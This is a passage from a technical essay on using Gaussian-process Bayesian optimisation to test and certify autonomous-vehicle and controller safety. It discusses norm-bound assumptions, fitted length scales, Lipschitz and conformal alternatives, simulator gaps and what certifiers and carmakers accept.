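With a Matérn 5/2 kernel, running 100 times as many tests multiplies the bound by about 4 for two parameters, 10 for five and 40 for 20. The bound grows as a power of the number of tests, and an exponent of 1 would mean that the result of one test gives no information about the others. For five parameters, Srinivas and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.86. Vakili and colleagues reduced it to 0.50, and no further large reduction is possible.

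The squared exponential has the slowest growth, but only for very large numbers of tests. With 20 parameters, (log t)²¹ is far larger than t for any number of tests a simulator could run, so the formula doesn't help a tester.

The same quantity, γ, also appears in bounds on how well the search performs. Regret is the difference between a test's result and the worst result anywhere. If the average regret shrinks towards zero, the search must eventually get close to the worst scenario. For the ordinary confidence-bound search, Vakili and colleagues list a bound on average regret that is proportional to γ/√t. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, this bound shrinks only if there are fewer than 2ν parameters, so at most four for Matérn 5/2 and two for Matérn 3/2. GUARD used Matérn 3/2 with five parameters, so the bound doesn't shrink in its case. A variant that divides its tests into independent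 batches has a bound that shrinks for any number of parameters, but this doesn't show that a particular search has run for long enough.

### Verifying a controller

Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues turned these bounds into a verification method in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018). Their method fits a separate Gaussian process to each part of a requirement, which avoids having to model the kinks in the robustness of the whole requirement.

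One of their examples is a drone that must stay below 3 metres when its battery is below 30%. The robustness is the larger of (battery level − 0.3) and (3 − altitude), because either enough charge or a low enough altitude satisfies the requirement.

1. Compute a lower confidence bound for each part in every scenario.
2. Combine the bounds with the same minima and maxima as the requirement. If the bounds are −0.1 for the battery part and 0.5 for the altitude part, the combined bound is 0.5.
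3. Simulate the scenario with the lowest combined bound and update both surrogates.
4. Stop with a certificate if the lowest combined bound is above zero, or with a counterexample if a run violates the requirement.

The certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the tester knows a norm bound for each part. The multiplier includes the sum of these bounds, so each extra part makes the intervals wider and the certificate harder to obtain.

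In experiments on a one-parameter function with a kink, separate surrogates found the minimum after about five tests in all 15 repetitions. A single surrogate took more than 35 tests and never found the minimum in five repetitions. In one plot, the true function lay partly outside the single surrogate's 95% interval, so a certificate based on that interval could have been wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested a simulated car climbing out of a valley, with five uncertain parameters. For one of the car's two controllers, a single surrogate found fewer failures than random sampling, while separate surrogates found many more. All these experiments count failures and none produces a certificate, so they support using the method to find failures but don't test its use for verification.

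### Nobody knows the norm

The certificate depends on B, and test results can show that a chosen B is too small but never that it is large enough. For example, the results of the two cut-in tests at gaps of 10 and 20 metres imply a norm of at least 1.13. If the braking fault in the earlier example made the car crash at 15 metres, the norm would be at least 8.67, but the results at 10 and 20 metres would be the same.

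With B = 5, the lower bound at 15 metres is 1.25 metres, so the method would certify the gap against a threshold of 1 metre. With B = 6, the lower bound is 0.91 metres, so the method would require another test. Whether the search finds the crash therefore depends on which value is chosen, and the two passes give no reason to prefer either.

Researchers in safe Bayesian optimisation have the same difficulty. They tune real machines, such as robots, and want to avoid dangerous settings while tuning. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm, uses the confidence bound to decide which settings are safe to try. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of replaces the bound's theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, so the guarantee no longer holds.

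*Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, describes finding a norm bound as a "largely unsolved" problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on such a bound, nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. It cites experiments in which a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. Even the worked example in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) avoids this problem, because it uses an artificial function whose norm is known to be 2 and sets the bound B to 3.

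*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) tries to estimate a sufficiently large B from the data and proves a safety theorem for the resulting search. Estimating B is better than guessing it, but any such estimate needs an assumption about how untested scenarios relate to tested ones. Without one, the two passes can't rule out the crash at 15 metres.

It is also an assumption that the metric belongs to the kernel's function class. The classes of the usual kernels all exclude functions with jumps. The squared exponential's class also excludes any metric that is flat over one part of the range and changes elsewhere. Several metrics had this shape in the right-turn scenario that Schütt and colleagues tested. If a metric is outside the class, no value of B is large enough.

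The level-set guarantee described earlier doesn't need B, because it assumes the metric is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues note that such a draw almost certainly has an infinite norm, so this is a different assumption.

### Fitted length scales and small multipliers

The theorems assume that the tester fixed the kernel in advance, but in practice the program usually fits the kernel's length scales to the same tests that the certificate relies on.

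A value of B also means little without the length scale. The smallest norm that allows the crash at 15 metres is 8.67 at a length scale of 10 metres, but only 1.66 at 2 metres. Setting B = 5 therefore excludes the crash at the longer length scale but allows it at the shorter one. If all the tests pass with similar results, fitting will tend to give a long length scale, which makes a certificate easier to obtain.

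Moss and colleagues avoided refitting by fixing their kernel's length scale and standard deviation at about 0.9 each. This stops the results from influencing the kernel, but it doesn't show that the kernel suits a runway detector. For data with outliers, the review of Gaussian processes in control mentions replacing the Gaussian process with a related model based on Student's t-distribution. That model's bound is wider but less sensitive to outliers.

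The multipliers in real searches are much smaller than the theory requires. GUARD used 0.5 in its straddle rule, compared with 10.1 in the example above. Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm performed better when they divided β by five, which cuts the multiplier by more than half. A small multiplier is reasonable when the aim is to find failures quickly, because the larger one the theory requires can send most tests to uncertain areas. But the tester can't treat the interval from a small multiplier as a guarantee.

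### Guarantees that don't need a norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a limit on the function's slope (a Lipschitz constant). Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses this limit to decide which settings are safe and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them. In their experiments, LoSBO was safe and found better settings than existing methods on several kinds of function.

Suppose an engineer can show that changing the gap by one metre never changes the minimum distance by more than one metre. A noise-free test with a minimum distance of 3 metres then proves that the minimum distance stays above the 1-metre threshold for every gap within 2 metres of the tested one. If every test gives 3 metres, 13 tests cover the range from 5 to 55 metres. With five parameters on the same scale, the tester would need more than 300,000 tests. The method also fails if the planner switches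 manoeuvres and the result jumps, because the slope then has no finite limit.

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about smoothness. The tester draws new scenarios from the operational distribution, runs them, and measures how many standard deviations each result lies from the surrogate's prediction. The tester then sets the interval around each prediction to a multiple of the standard deviation large enough to cover nearly all of these errors. With 99 new scenarios, using the largest error gives an interval that covers the result of the next random scenario with probability at least 99%.

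If the lower end of the conformal prediction interval is above the failure threshold everywhere, the chance that the next random scenario fails is at most 1%. Lowering this bound to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 new runs, so conformal prediction saves few runs when failures have to be very rare.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that instead adjusts the interval during the search, aiming to keep the share of unsafe tests below a target. This is useful for tuning a machine, but a low share of unsafe tests does not rule out a failure region that the search never entered.

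Random testing also gives a valid upper limit on the failure probability. If N scenarios drawn at random from the operational distribution all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs, or three weeks at a minute each. The tests chosen by Bayesian optimisation don't count towards N, because they are not random draws. A tester who needs a defensible claim can use the search to find and fix failures, then run a separate random sample on the finished software.

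### What a better surrogate can't repair

Every bound so far applies to the simulator's result as a function of the chosen parameters. Even a perfect certificate would not cover failures that depend on a parameter left out of the logical scenario, such as the sun's angle in the earlier example.

Differences between the simulator and the real world are harder to handle. If the simulator overstates the minimum distance by at most half a metre, the tester can raise the threshold from 1 to 1.5 metres. But finding that limit requires real tests, and the error may be larger in dangerous scenarios, where real tests are hardest to stage. A second Gaussian process could model the error, as in multi-fidelity search, but it would need its own norm bound and have far fewer results to learn from.

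Ghosh and colleagues treated some of the simulator's physical settings as uncertain parameters, because they are only estimates of the true values. This works for a quantity such as road friction, whose plausible range engineers know, but it can't add a physical effect the simulator doesn't model.

A software update creates another gap, because the old results describe the old version. They may still help to choose new tests, but a small code change can create a failure where the old software passed. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCoMagic, a method that searches for scenarios in which two versions behave most differently. Practitioners thought it could help with regression testing. It looks for behaviour that has got worse, so it can't detect a fault that both versions share.

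Song and colleagues asked five practitioners at a carmaker to rate the importance of 12 open questions about testing from 1 to 5. The credibility of simulators and their difference from the real world scored 4.20, and reusing safety evidence across software updates scored 3.80. Handling the infinite number of possible scenarios, the problem Bayesian optimisation addresses, scored 3.20. Five people at one company are a very small sample, but their ratings suggest that a more efficient search would not solve the problems that concern them most.

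### What certifiers and carmakers accept

UN Regulation 157 allows manufacturers to use simulation to help demonstrate the safety of a lane-keeping system, especially in scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track. The manufacturer must validate the simulator for those scenarios by comparing its results with physical tests. A Gaussian process certificate would not remove that requirement, because it assumes the simulator's results are accurate.

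The clearest claim of regulatory use involves the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was "currently being used to supplement the FAA certification process" for the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Two of the four authors worked at Xwing, an aviation company. Their statement doesn't show that the FAA accepted a failure probability from a surrogate, or that it certified the aircraft.

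Song and colleagues, who worked with 21 practitioners, give a more detailed picture of carmakers' needs. They searched for research on end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network covers most of the path from sensor data to driving decisions, and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. They describe none of the 17 methods as Bayesian optimisation. Eight used other kinds of search or constraints, four used reinforcement learning, and the rest used generative models, small changes to images or recorded driving data. The narrow topic limits what this shows about the wider industry.

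The practitioners said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation, and named the large number of parameters as its main limitation. They also liked a method that uses a car's braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest scenario it could still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. The method needs no surrogate, and a failure in such a scenario is easy to interpret.

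Many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, so a search would have had no parameters to change. Practitioners also doubted the realism of many generated scenarios and found multi-stage methods hard to fit into their existing tools.

The two questions the practitioners rated highest, at 4.40 each, were how an end-to-end design changes testing and how to argue that the testing is complete. Sixteen of the 17 papers were about generating critical scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. The method in that paper learns realistic parameter ranges from recorded driving and uses them to cover the scenario space more systematically. The practitioners found the paper highly relevant, but they still didn't know what level of coverage to aim for or how a coverage figure would relate to safety.
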